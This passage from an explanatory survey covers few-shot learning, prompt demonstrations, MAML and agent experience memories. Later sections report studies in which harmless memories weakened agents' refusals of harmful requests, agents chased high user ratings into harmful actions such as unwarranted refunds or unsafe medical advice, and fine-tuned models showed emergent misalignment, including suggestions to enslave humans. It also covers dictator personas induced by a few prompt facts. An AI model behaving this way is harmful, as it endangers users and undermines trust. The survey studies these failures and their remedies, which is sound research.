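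In *Mind the instructions*, Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) retested many of these choices together, using LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion weights and Alpaca, a version tuned to follow instructions. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with three possible answers and test questions written to mislead models. Across 1,536 combinations of model and prompt design, accuracy ranged from below chance to 67%.

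Balancing the labels, or using five demonstrations instead of two, brought small average gains that were not statistically significant. Using a single label for all the demonstrations, however, reduced the accuracy of the larger models. This agrees with Liu's 2026 result, described earlier, that one-label prompts nearly stopped small models from giving the other label. A moderate imbalance therefore seems much less harmful than an extreme one. The wording of the instruction had by far the largest effect. Calibration, Zhao and colleagues' correction for label biases, lowered average accuracy for all but the smallest models, and its effect varied a lot between prompts.

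Weber and colleagues sampled the demonstrations at random and did not measure the effect of order separately, so their results do not contradict Lu and colleagues' finding. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which mixing the labels through the prompt worked better than grouping the demonstrations by class. Mixing the labels is an easy precaution for the request sorter.

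Weber and colleagues also compared prompting with ordinary fine-tuning, without MAML, on datasets that contain shortcuts. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in one dataset but not in general, like the Saturday rule. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, and tested all the models on data where the shortcuts fail. The fine-tuned models lost far more accuracy than the prompted ones. One reason may be that a shortcut that holds only on average is hard to detect in a handful of demonstrations but easy to detect in thousands of fine-tuning examples. The result doesn't show that a language model would ignore a pattern that all five of its demonstrations share.

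### Too many demonstrations

The error formula implies that more examples should always help a learner that uses them well. Tang and colleagues found that this often does not hold for prompts. They tested seven language models on sorting software requirements, for example by whether they describe what a program must do or a quality such as security. They gave the models between 0 and 160 demonstrations, choosing for each query the ones that shared the most distinctive words with it.

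On the larger of two datasets, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B did best with about 5 to 20 demonstrations and then slowly got worse. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral-7B kept improving, and LLaMA-3.2-3B declined from the start. With 12 categories instead of two, the two LLaMA models and Gemma declined sharply, the GPT models did not drop much, and DeepSeek-V3 gained noticeably between 120 and 160 demonstrations.

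Tang and colleagues call the decline over-prompting, but it isn't necessarily overfitting. They added the most similar demonstrations first, so longer prompts included less relevant demonstrations as well as more of them. LLaMA-3.2-3B also began to give several categories for one requirement, which suggests that it had stopped following the task in a long prompt. If it had been following its demonstrations too closely, it would have copied their format.

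The best number of demonstrations also depended on how well the categories matched what the models had already learned. The smaller dataset's labels followed a 2011 standard for software quality. After the researchers relabelled it using the 2023 version, all the models did best with fewer demonstrations than before. In Bayesian terms, the new labels had a higher prior, so the models needed less evidence.

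### When similar demonstrations cut accuracy to 26.5%

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, found a much larger drop. They gave language models worked solutions that the models had produced themselves on training problems. In one version they picked three successful solutions at random for each test problem. In another they retrieved three whose text was most similar to the test problem. The table also includes short written rules that the models extracted from their attempts:

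| Model and task | No examples | Three random | Three retrieved | Extracted rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B, competition mathematics | 87.5% | 68.1% | 26.5% | 88.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, competition mathematics | 67.7% | 77.9% | 74.1% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, finding a name in a list | 31.3% | 46.1% | 44.0% | 37.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, following detailed instructions | 39.8% | 34.6% | 37.4% | 41.6% |

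Replacing random demonstrations with retrieved ones cut Ministral's accuracy on mathematics from 68.10% to 26.50%. The same change moved the other three scores by less than four points, and one of them rose.

The swap changed more than the similarity of the examples, so the collapse in accuracy doesn't establish that Ministral overfitted to similar ones. The retrieved solutions came only from harder problems, which the model had sometimes failed to solve. They were also longer, and the average prompt grew from 3,859 to 11,112 tokens. When Zhang and colleagues retrieved only one solution, the prompt shrank to 3,807 tokens and accuracy returned to 68.5%. Similarity and difficulty alone therefore can't explain the collapse, which was probably caused by the length of the prompt, the number of difficult solutions in it, or both.

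With three retrieved solutions, 64.3% of Ministral's responses wrongly copied the answer to a demonstration, compared with 15.1% for random solutions and 14.9% for one retrieved solution. Since 73.5% of all responses were wrong, copying could account for most of the errors. This differs from learning a false rule such as the Saturday one, because the model seems to have treated a demonstration as the problem to solve. An agent that retrieves its own past work as demonstrations could make the same mistake.

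In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues controlled for quality by using a reworded version of the test problem as the demonstration. One such demonstration raised accuracy well above what the model achieved with no demonstrations or with irrelevant ones. When they lengthened the prompt by repeating that demonstration, accuracy rose further at first but eventually fell below the score with no demonstrations. The repeats added no misleading content, so length alone can lower accuracy.

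### Remedies and the evidence for them

For gradient adaptation, the simplest remedy is to make the update smaller by taking fewer steps, taking smaller steps or adapting fewer weights. The penalty in implicit MAML also shrinks the update. In the refund example it gives α = 1/(1 + λ), so the best λ is σ²/(Kτ²), which is 4 for one example and 0.25 for 16. A developer with data from many past firms can use it to estimate τ² and σ², or can try several settings on separate firms with the same K as in use. Support for smaller updates comes from theory and small meta-trained networks. None of these studies tested smaller updates on a language model fine-tuned without MAML.

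Varied examples can break an accidental pattern, such as refund examples that all mention a Saturday. In Weber and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on data without the usual shortcuts greatly improved results on the difficult test sets, but removing the shortcuts from demonstrations hardly affected prompted models. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, tested a method that retrieves demonstrations relevant to the query and different from each other. On eight test sets that differed from the demonstrations in misleading ways, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy on four and lowered it on four. The method could choose from up to 44,000 labelled examples, which a firm with 40 sorted requests doesn't have.

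In Honda and Oka's own remedy, a language model writes a reason for every possible label of each demonstration, including the wrong ones. The prompted model then does the same for the query before choosing a label. The request sorter would have to write a reason for each of the three categories before picking one. For each of five models, this method with eight demonstrations beat both plain demonstrations and demonstrations with a single explanation on six to eight of the eight shifted test sets.

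The method raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting paraphrases from 65.2% to 70.9% on pairs of questions designed to mislead it, but lowered its accuracy from 83.7% to 78.9% on pairs like those in the demonstrations. It also takes more computation because the answers are longer. Explaining only the correct label helped GPT-4o little more than asking it to think step by step, so the benefit seems to come from considering the alternatives.

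Extracted rules replace long demonstrations with a few sentences. For Ministral, they avoided the harm the solutions had done, but its final score of 88.3% was hardly better than the 87.5% it got without examples. In the two cases where random demonstrations helped, the rules helped less, presumably because the extraction lost useful detail. Zhang and colleagues tested three automatic methods for improving prompts, two of which extract such lessons, on 15 combinations of model and task. The best of the three significantly beat the simple baselines in only five combinations. Gains were larger when a model's failures resembled each other, and some came from better-formatted answers rather than better reasoning.

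A firm could therefore write its rule for borderline complaints into the prompt, keep one or two short demonstrations, and compare this prompt with the original nine demonstrations on requests that appear in neither.

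## Errors from small samples in deployed agents

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers drew the support set at random and only scored the model's answers. A deployed agent, by contrast, collects its own examples, so its past actions affect what it learns from next. Examples collected close together also tend to resemble each other. If the agent saves its finished work for later use, its answers, including the wrong ones, become demonstrations.

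The robot example below is about MAML. Nearly all the other evidence comes from agents that keep their weights fixed and put past experience in the prompt.

### When 16 observations are worth four

Suppose the request sorter estimates a firm's average refund time from its last 16 refunds. A backlog at the bank delays several refunds in a row, so neighbouring refund times are alike. Say the correlation is 0.6 between one refund and the next, 0.6² = 0.36 between refunds two places apart, and so on. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise average. R Documentation's *ESS {LaplacesDemon}* gives the usual formula, there for the output of statistical simulations:

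effective sample size = n / (1 + 2 Σ ρₖ)

Here n is the number of observations and ρₖ is the correlation between observations k places apart. The correlations add up to 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5, so the 16 refunds carry about as much information as 16/4 = 4 independent ones. The formula is exact only for a long series. For 16 observations, the correct figure is about 4.5.

In the refund model from the previous section, a learner tuned for 16 independent refunds moves 0.8 of the way towards their mean. If the 16 refunds carry only as much information as four independent ones, its expected squared error is 0.68 instead of 0.20, and the best fraction to move would be 0.5.

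The loss is greater when all the observations share a cause. If 16 requests come from one customer and every pair has a correlation of 0.6, they carry as much information as 16/(1 + 15 × 0.6) = 1.6 independent requests. More requests from that customer can never raise this total above 1/0.6, or about 1.7, so a single request from somebody else would add more than all of them.

A gradient step on the average loss gives all 16 examples equal weight, even if some repeat others. An in-context learner could learn to discount repeats, but only if its training tasks contained similar repeats.

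### A robot that learns from its last few moments

In 2018, Anusha Nagabandi, Ignasi Clavera and colleagues used MAML to train a model that predicts how a small legged robot will move. Each task was a short stretch of time, with the robot's last few moments as the support set and the moments that followed as the query set. With this model, the robot could adapt to losing a leg.

A warehouse robot might take ten readings a second and update its model's weights from the last 16. If all 16 come from a wet patch where its wheels slip, the updated model predicts slipping everywhere. When the robot reaches dry floor, it turns its wheels too far and overshoots.

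MAML can partly allow for correlated readings because its outer loop trains on stretches of time that contain them. If 16 correlated readings usually carry as much information as four independent ones, the outer loop will favour starting weights that suit four, and step sizes too if it learns them. The model then overreacts only when readings are more strongly correlated in use than they were in training.

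The robot could instead use every fifth reading. The correlation between neighbouring readings would fall to 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, and 16 readings would be worth nearly 14 independent ones. But they would span 7.5 seconds instead of 1.5, so the robot would take much longer to notice a real change in the floor.

The robot's own behaviour can also limit what it learns. If it slows down after slipping, its next readings all come from slow driving and can't show whether fast driving has become safe again.

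The wet patch does little lasting harm if every update starts from the same meta-trained weights, because the bad readings stop affecting the weights when they leave the window after 1.6 seconds. If an agent saves its experience permanently, bad readings can keep affecting it indefinitely.

### How one mistake spreads through an experience memory

An experience memory is an agent's store of past tasks and actions, which it retrieves as demonstrations. For the request sorter, it might hold every request so far and the category the agent chose for it. When a new request arrives, the agent searches for the most similar old ones and adds them to the prompt with their categories.

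Suppose a customer writes that a router arrived cracked and asks where the replacement is. The firm would file this under "Refund/Exchange", but the agent chooses "Order Tracking". Nobody notices, and the error spreads as follows:

1. The agent stores the request with the wrong category.
2. A week later, another customer asks about the replacement for a cracked phone. The search retrieves the router request because the two are so similar.
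3. The agent imitates the old answer and chooses "Order Tracking" again.
4. It stores this answer too. The next request about a cracked item retrieves both, and they agree with each other.

The two wrong examples look like separate pieces of evidence, but the second is a copy of the first. In the earlier Bayesian example, each demonstration multiplied the odds of a reading by 5. A model that treated these two as independent would multiply the odds by 25, although the second example should add almost nothing.

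Suppose the agent stores every run, right or wrong, and gets 40% of requests wrong without examples. With a retrieved example, it copies the example's category half the time and works out the answer itself otherwise. If the memory contains only correct examples, the agent gets 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 40% = 20% wrong. Once these runs have replaced the original examples, 20% of the memory is wrong and the error rate rises to 0.5 × 20% + 20% = 30%. With further replacements it rises to 35%, then 37.5%, and approaches 40%, the same error rate as with no examples.

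The memory can do more harm than good if the agent sometimes misapplies a correct example. If this happens one in ten times that the agent copies, its error rate settles at about 45%, compared with 25% if the memory still held only correct examples.

### Storing only checked runs

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* on three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One agent wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records (2,392 tasks), one planned a car's path (2,000 tasks), and one identified attacks on a network (1,200 tasks). Each started with 100 or 180 past cases in memory and retrieved one to four cases for each new task.

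The researchers compared four rules for adding new runs to the same starting memory:

| Runs added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| All | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Those that matched the correct answer | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

Agents that stored every run did worse than agents that stored none, even though the memory for health records grew from 100 cases to 2,411. Storing only correct runs more than doubled accuracy on health records.

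The more closely a retrieved task resembled the new one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output, an effect Xiong and colleagues call experience-following. Close matches become more common as a memory grows, so this effect makes a good memory more useful and a bad one more harmful.

To check that errors in memory were responsible, the researchers repeated the driving test with the same retrieved cases but replaced the agent's stored paths with the correct ones. The agent improved immediately. When it stored every run, or every run the language model approved, the gap between using its own paths and using the correct ones widened over time, as expected if errors spread from run to run. When it stored only runs that passed a strict check, the gap closed. In a separate test, adding random errors to a fixed starting memory made performance drop quickly within 500 tasks, so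 bad examples do harm even when the agent adds no new ones.

The main limitation is the check, which Xiong and colleagues describe as human evaluation but simulated by comparing each output with the known answer. A firm that wanted the same result on health records would need a reliable person to check all 2,392 runs. A language model is cheaper, but the driving agent did worse when a language model approved the additions than when nothing was added.

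Deletion has the same weakness. One rule removed a case if the agent had retrieved it several times and the resulting runs were poor on average. When runs were judged against the correct answers, this rule raised accuracy by about four points on health records and network attacks and by one point on driving. It mostly removed cases that looked similar to new tasks but led to different outputs. When a language model judged the runs instead, the same rule lowered accuracy from 60.67% to 53.08% on network attacks and by three points on driving. The model's mistakes now removed good cases as well as letting bad ones in.

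A second rule deleted cases that the agent had rarely retrieved. It usually changed accuracy by less than two points and cut the strictly checked health-records memory from 1,012 cases to 302. In the request sorter, though, this rule might delete the swollen-battery examples because few customers report that problem, even though the examples matter most when a customer does.

Removing near-duplicates addresses the correlation between examples more directly. In *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents*, Shen, Zha and colleagues (2026) grouped similar memories and kept one from each group. A medium-sized memory built this way could outperform the full one, even though the full one always supplied closer matches. Keeping too few memories lost essential information. The method makes the examples more varied but doesn't check whether they are right, so it might keep a wrong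 one, such as the cracked router.

### Errors that return through rules

Instead of whole runs, many agents store short lessons like the extracted rules in the previous section. For example, a lesson might be "requests about replacements go to Order Tracking". The language model that writes the lesson has to guess which of the run's actions mattered and when the lesson applies. This is support-set overfitting again, often with a support set of one run.

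Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, looked at tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts without memory but failed with memory. Of 355 such failures, a language model traced 52% to a memory that the agent had followed. The memory was wrong in 70 cases. In others, the agent applied a sound lesson to the wrong situation, misused it or overlooked a better one. In ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents explore through text commands, the agent had a stored rule that a task was finished once an object sat beside a lit lamp. The run that produced the rule contradicted it, but the agent saw only the rule and stopped too early.

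Some of these failures would have happened anyway. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved. A fair test of a memory has to compare the agent's failure rate with this baseline, not with zero.

The proposed remedy links each lesson to a summary of its source run and to the full record, which the agent can open when a lesson is unclear, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run. Across eight sets of tasks, the average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the links. On tasks the agent usually solved, the failure rate was 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the links. The links increased the cost per task by 17% compared with the lessons alone. The method puts every lesson in the prompt, so it would need a search step for a large memory. The memory also stayed fixed during testing, so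 the experiment doesn't show what happens when new runs produce new lessons.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) studied that case in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. If the firm finds and deletes the rule about replacements, the memory still contains dozens of runs in which the agent followed it. The next time a language model extracts lessons from these runs, it may write the same rule again, because the agent consistently sent replacements to "Order Tracking" in them. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction.

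They ran each agent through ten rounds of training tasks, with a memory update after each task or round, and then tested it on separate tasks with the memory frozen. One of the methods was ExpeL, which keeps a list of rules drawn from past runs. These were the success rates on ALFWorld:

| Model | No memory | ExpeL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 29.3% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.4% | 88.0% |
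| Gemma-4-31B | 72.7% | 96.7% |

The same method ruined one agent's performance and greatly improved that of two others, so stored rules aren't always harmful. The two that improved were already much better at the tasks. They may have written better rules or been better at ignoring bad ones, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The evidence that errors return through new rules is only correlational. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on tasks where it didn't. They then looked at rules drawn from runs in which the agent had seen a flagged rule. In most of six settings, these newer rules were more likely to be flagged too, by up to 55 percentage points. However, hard tasks could produce the same pattern, because rules that an agent retrieves mainly on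 hard tasks will look harmful, and so will any later rules it uses on the same kind of task. The researchers also lack the group sizes needed to judge how reliable the differences are.

In a more direct experiment, Qwen3-Coder-Next received correct rules, deliberately wrong rules or no rules. It solved 40% of the tasks with correct rules, 20% with wrong ones and 23% with none. With only 30 tasks, the difference between wrong rules and no rules is about one task. The experiment also measured only a rule's immediate effect, not its effect when it is reused in later rounds.

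### Guidance that the agent throws away

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to store runs and their outcomes, but not lessons drawn from them. For each new task, the agent retrieves similar runs and either uses them directly or has a language model write guidance from them. It chooses based on what worked on similar past tasks. It discards any guidance after the task.

This method solved an average of 59.9% of tasks across three test environments and three models, compared with 53.5% for storing and retrieving runs alone, 49.0% for storing rules alone and 49.3% for storing both. Writing the same kind of guidance but saving it for later tasks lowered Llama-4-Scout's success on ALFWorld from 54.7% to 26.7%. In three other comparisons, it lowered success by 3 to 12 points.

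Errors can still persist when guidance is temporary, because bad guidance can lead to a bad run, which the agent then stores. The agent also has to work out reliable knowledge again each time. Keeping only the rules that pass a check is a compromise, but it had mixed results. On a simulated shopping site, using GPT-5.5 to filter new rules raised the rule-storing agent's success from 38.7% to 46.0%, but adding the filtered rules to the agent with temporary guidance lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

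Other studies disagree about whether lessons are better than raw runs. Shen and colleagues found that lessons worked better for shopping and software repair, where the full records contain a lot of irrelevant detail, and slightly worse for mathematics. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports 76.6% accuracy with raw runs and 43.2% with lessons that a language model kept revising as new tasks arrived. In some cases, the agent got worse at the problems from which it had drawn its lessons.

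Repeated rewriting may explain part of the disagreement, because each revision starts from the errors of the last one. However, when the model could add lessons but not rewrite old ones, accuracy rose only to 50.0%. Most of the loss therefore came from something else, such as grouping unrelated runs or stating lessons too broadly. Keeping the original runs is a sensible precaution, since an agent that has only the lessons can't correct them.

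### When memory weakens refusals

An agent's memory can also make it less safe without containing anything harmful. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent solve ordinary software problems for three rounds and summarise its strategies. They then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its prompt. The model's weights were the same in both tests, but adding the strategies lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of attacks that succeeded from 0.6% to 20.6%.

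One explanation is that the examples are unrepresentative. Ordinary tasks give the agent many examples of getting things done and almost none of declining to act, so if we treat them as a support set for deciding whether to act, nearly all of them have the same label.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found the same decline in all seven models they tested, using experience from harmless tasks only. They also checked whether longer prompts were to blame, by replacing the retrieved experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the share of harmful web-browsing tasks in which the attack succeeded:

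| Model | No experience | Retrieved experience | Extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the experience therefore caused most of the change. Retrieving more past examples at once made GPT-4o even less safe, although each example was harmless.

Part of the decline may reflect greater skill rather than greater willingness. In some of the cases that had turned unsafe, Zhao and colleagues found that the agent had already been trying to do the harmful task, and the experience had mainly corrected the format of its commands so that it could complete it. Such cases made up as much as 17% of those that turned unsafe in the browsing test and between 18% and 39% in a household simulation. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*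 (2026) similarly reports that stored instructions for harmless tasks raised both accuracy on harmless requests and the rate of unsafe actions on harmful ones, by an average of 10.3 points each. Instructions that experts had selected also made the agents less safe, so carefully checking each one for harmful content would not solve the problem.

### When an agent chases good ratings

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from its memory. Suppose the request sorter can now issue refunds and stores the customer's rating with each finished case. Customers who get refunds tend to give high ratings. An agent that repeats what earned high ratings before may start offering refunds to people who never asked for one.

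Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases of this kind in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a history of actions and ratings, followed by a new request in which the highly rated action would be harmful. In one medical case, reassurance had received high ratings, and the agent told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the harmful action in more than 60% of cases. Without the history, none of the models chose it. The researchers built the histories to be misleading, so these figures don't show how often real histories would mislead an agent.

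They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test requests after every tenth round. Its safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then begun to associate refunds with good ratings. This is one simulated history with ten test requests per check, so the timing means little, but it shows that a memory can pass many checks and then become unsafe because of one new entry.

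For comparison, Shao and colleagues tested models that updated their own weights through gradient training, without MAML, on problems the models had invented. Their safety declined gradually, and additional safety training only partly reversed the decline.

Biased user ratings make the effects of a misleading memory worse. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), agents with contaminated memories gave unsafe responses in about 76% of cases in the first round and 80% in the third. When users also rewarded the wrong behaviour, the rate rose from 72% to 88%.

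The simplest remedy is to tell the agent that its memories are only for reference and that it must decide for itself. In Shao and colleagues' tests, this instruction raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%, and lowered the rate of harmful actions in the rating cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. In *MemEvoBench*, explicit safety guidelines in the prompt reduced the rate of unsafe answers to questions from 76.2% to 55.5% in the first round but failed entirely when the agent had to carry out a series of steps.

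Another remedy is to store examples of refusals. Zhao and colleagues added experience from 50 harmful tasks to the memory. Safety got worse when this experience showed only harmful tasks that the agent had completed. When it included refusals, safety declined much less, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it had begun to refuse them too. A developer who stores refusals therefore also needs examples of similar requests that the agent should accept. The request sorter's memory might pair an unjustified refund request that the agent declined with a justified one that it granted.

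None of these remedies restored the original level of safety without a drawback. As with the swollen batteries, the firm can also use ordinary software, here to check each refund against the order and the firm's policy before paying it.

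## When a few examples change behaviour outside the task

An agent whose memory is full of ordinary work can refuse fewer harmful requests, even though none of the examples in its memory demonstrate this. Fine-tuning and prompting can have similar side effects, even on questions unrelated to the task.

Suppose the firm wants its request sorter to also write replies, and supplies 20 examples in which a clerk brushed off complaints about late parcels. Rules that fit these examples include being curt about late parcels, being curt with every customer, and writing as someone who doesn't care what happens to people. The support set can't rule out the two broader rules because it contains only one kind of request. Neither can a query set of more parcel complaints, since all three rules give the same answers there.

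### Emergent misalignment after fine-tuning

Betley, Tan and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. They asked it neutral, open-ended questions unrelated to code. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. Its answers included a suggestion that humans should be enslaved, and dangerous advice to a user who only said they were bored. The training data contained no such views. They call this spread from a narrow kind of bad example to broadly harmful behaviour emergent misalignment.

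*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment's two control datasets. One contained secure code. The other contained the same insecure answers as the main dataset, but the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither made the model misaligned on the standard questions. The second control is more informative because its answers are identical to those in the main dataset. The same flawed code suggests a malicious writer when the flaw is hidden from an unsuspecting user, but a helpful one when a teacher has asked for it. The secure-code control is weaker because it shares less than 5% of its prompts with the main dataset, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

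All of this uses ordinary fine-tuning without MAML, and far more than a few examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* tests thirteen datasets that cause the effect and requires at least 4,000 examples from each, so that a weak result is unlikely to be due to a lack of data.

Researchers also disagree about how reliably the effect occurs. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested models with 8 to 671 billion weights and found it consistently only in those with more than 200 billion, but other groups have produced it in models with 8 to 32 billion. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data.

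### Why training may find the broad rule

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, studied why a model learns general misalignment instead of just the narrow task. They found that it can learn just the narrow task if training includes a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. Without the penalty, the model learns the general solution, which has a lower loss than the narrow one, is less affected by small disturbances, and has more influence on the model's predictions of ordinary pretraining text.

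A model with two weights shows how this could happen. Let h measure how harmful an answer is, from 0 to 1. The weight s affects every answer, and the weight n affects only answers in contexts like the training data:

In contexts like the training data: h = 2s + n

Elsewhere: h = 2s

The factor of 2 represents a general tendency that pretraining has made strong. Both weights start at 0, and every training example has h = 1. With squared error, the gradient for s is always twice the gradient for n, so s moves twice as far. Training ends at s = 0.4 and n = 0.2. Answers outside the task then have h = 0.8, although no training example required this. The narrow solution, s = 0 and n = 1, fits the examples equally well but is more than twice as far from the starting point.

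Soligo and colleagues also report that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets end up with the same internal direction for misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues dispute this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). In one model, the directions learned from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from the model trained on medical advice lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised the rate to 15.3%.

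Li and colleagues also found that the harm was weaker for prompts further from the training data. They measured the distance of 822 chatbot prompts from that data using the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers was −0.73. A language model scored the answers, and its scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.6. Still, the result suggests that the general tendency in the two-weight example should be weaker for questions further from the training data. A change in the tone of the firm's replies would then affect answers to other customer messages more than answers to unrelated questions, such as those about chemistry.

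### Smaller datasets, and the missing test of MAML

Less extreme changes can come from much smaller datasets. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 answers, most of them measured in tone and factually defensible. After fine-tuning on 200 right-leaning answers about economics, the model also moved to the right on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, while left-leaning answers moved it to the left. The average shifts were 0.19 to the right and 0.17 to the left, on a scale from 0 to 1.

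A set of 50 answers about workplace policy, written like a consultant's advice, produced about 90% of the left-leaning shift. A firm could easily build such a dataset without political intent. The effect was smaller in Gemma-3, an open model with 12 billion weights, at 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left.

To compare prompting with fine-tuning, Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt. On economics questions, this produced most of the shift that fine-tuning had produced. On other subjects, it usually moved the model in the same direction, but much less. The prompt had only five examples, while fine-tuning made four passes over as many as 200, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the amount of data. Prompting is still a quick way to check for such shifts before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning could still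 be harmful even if the prompt changes nothing.

A single example may be enough to change behaviour outside the task if the optimisation is strong. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* describes a vector optimised to make a model write one piece of harmful code. Adding this vector to the model's activations also made harmful answers to unrelated questions more likely. The model's weights stay fixed, so this method uses neither MAML nor fine-tuning.

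No published experiment appears to test whether MAML has comparable side effects. Most MAML research uses small image classifiers, which have no general character to change, so it provides little evidence on the question. With a language model, MAML's outer loop would measure only how well the adapted model answers the task's query set. It would not penalise changes elsewhere unless the developer added questions from outside the task to the outer loss.

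The closest work, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), uses MAML's ideas to defend against deliberate attacks. The inner loop simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model for harmful use, and the outer loop adjusts the starting weights so that the attack fails. The method uses first-order MAML's approximation. Defending against attacks is a different problem from preventing a benign support set from changing the model too much.

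### A new persona from about ten facts

Prompts can change a model's behaviour broadly with far fewer examples. In a February 2026 post, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B biographical facts about a notorious dictator, written as questions with first-person answers. Each fact was harmless, and none was about politics or ethics. With about six facts in the prompt, the model identified itself as the dictator half the time.

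The researchers also asked five open-ended questions unrelated to the facts, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. With about ten facts, its alignment score fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. The drop was smaller on a broader set of 38 questions, from about 91 to 74, partly because the persona had little effect on the answers to many of the added questions. GPT-4.1 was less affected. Even with 32 facts, its score on the five questions stayed between 70 and 80, although it identified itself as the dictator about 90% of the time.

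These scores are rough. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and each score for the five questions comes from 100 answers, 20 per question. Answers to the same question tend to be alike, so the effective sample size is closer to five than to 100. The results for five and 38 questions differ widely, which shows how much the choice of questions matters.

Bayesian task inference can explain why so few facts are enough. A broad explanation can become the more likely one after a few examples, even if it started out far less plausible. Suppose each odd answer in the prompt has a 1 in 10 chance of occurring as a separate exception to the model's usual behaviour, while a single persona with a prior probability of 1 in 100,000 would account for all of them. Each answer then raises the odds of the persona over separate exceptions tenfold, so the two explanations are equally likely after five answers, and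 the persona is a thousand times as likely after eight.

Three other datasets, about German cities, Israeli dishes and the names of birds, had essentially no effect with up to 90 facts. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt can bring out a persona only if the pretraining text describes it well and the facts all point to it. This explanation fits the Bayesian account, but they proposed it after seeing which datasets failed.

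The model may also have understood the prompt correctly, since someone who supplies ten first-person facts about a dictator could well want the model to play him. In a comment, Berczi calls the prompted personas "largely role-play". That explanation makes the result less mysterious, but a deployed agent can still do harm while playing a role. For example, if the request sorter's demonstrations all came from one rude clerk, it might start writing like that clerk in every reply.

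### One set of odds for prompts and fine-tuning

Berczi and colleagues propose that fine-tuning and prompting change the same quantity, the odds that the model will adopt a persona. They add a term for fine-tuning to the log-odds formula of Bigelow and colleagues:

log odds of a persona = log prior odds + shift from fine-tuning + shift from the prompt

If this is right, examples in a prompt should be able to cancel the effect of fine-tuning, but less and less as fine-tuning continues. Berczi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 90 facts about the dictator. They then added contrary examples to the prompt, showing an ordinary assistant answering that it was an AI.

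After two passes over the training data, the model claimed to be the dictator 71% of the time, and contrary examples reversed 68% of the drop in alignment score that fine-tuning had caused. After five passes, it made the claim 99% of the time, and contrary examples reversed only 14% of the drop.

The formula predicts a difference of this kind. The natural log odds are about 0.9 for the 71% probability after two passes and 4.6 for the 99% probability after five. If the contrary examples lowered the log odds by 3 in both cases, the model's answers would identify it as the dictator 11% of the time after two passes and 83% of the time after five. This comparison is only rough, because the recovery figures are about alignment and the formula is about identity. The researchers have not yet fitted the formula to both kinds of change at once.

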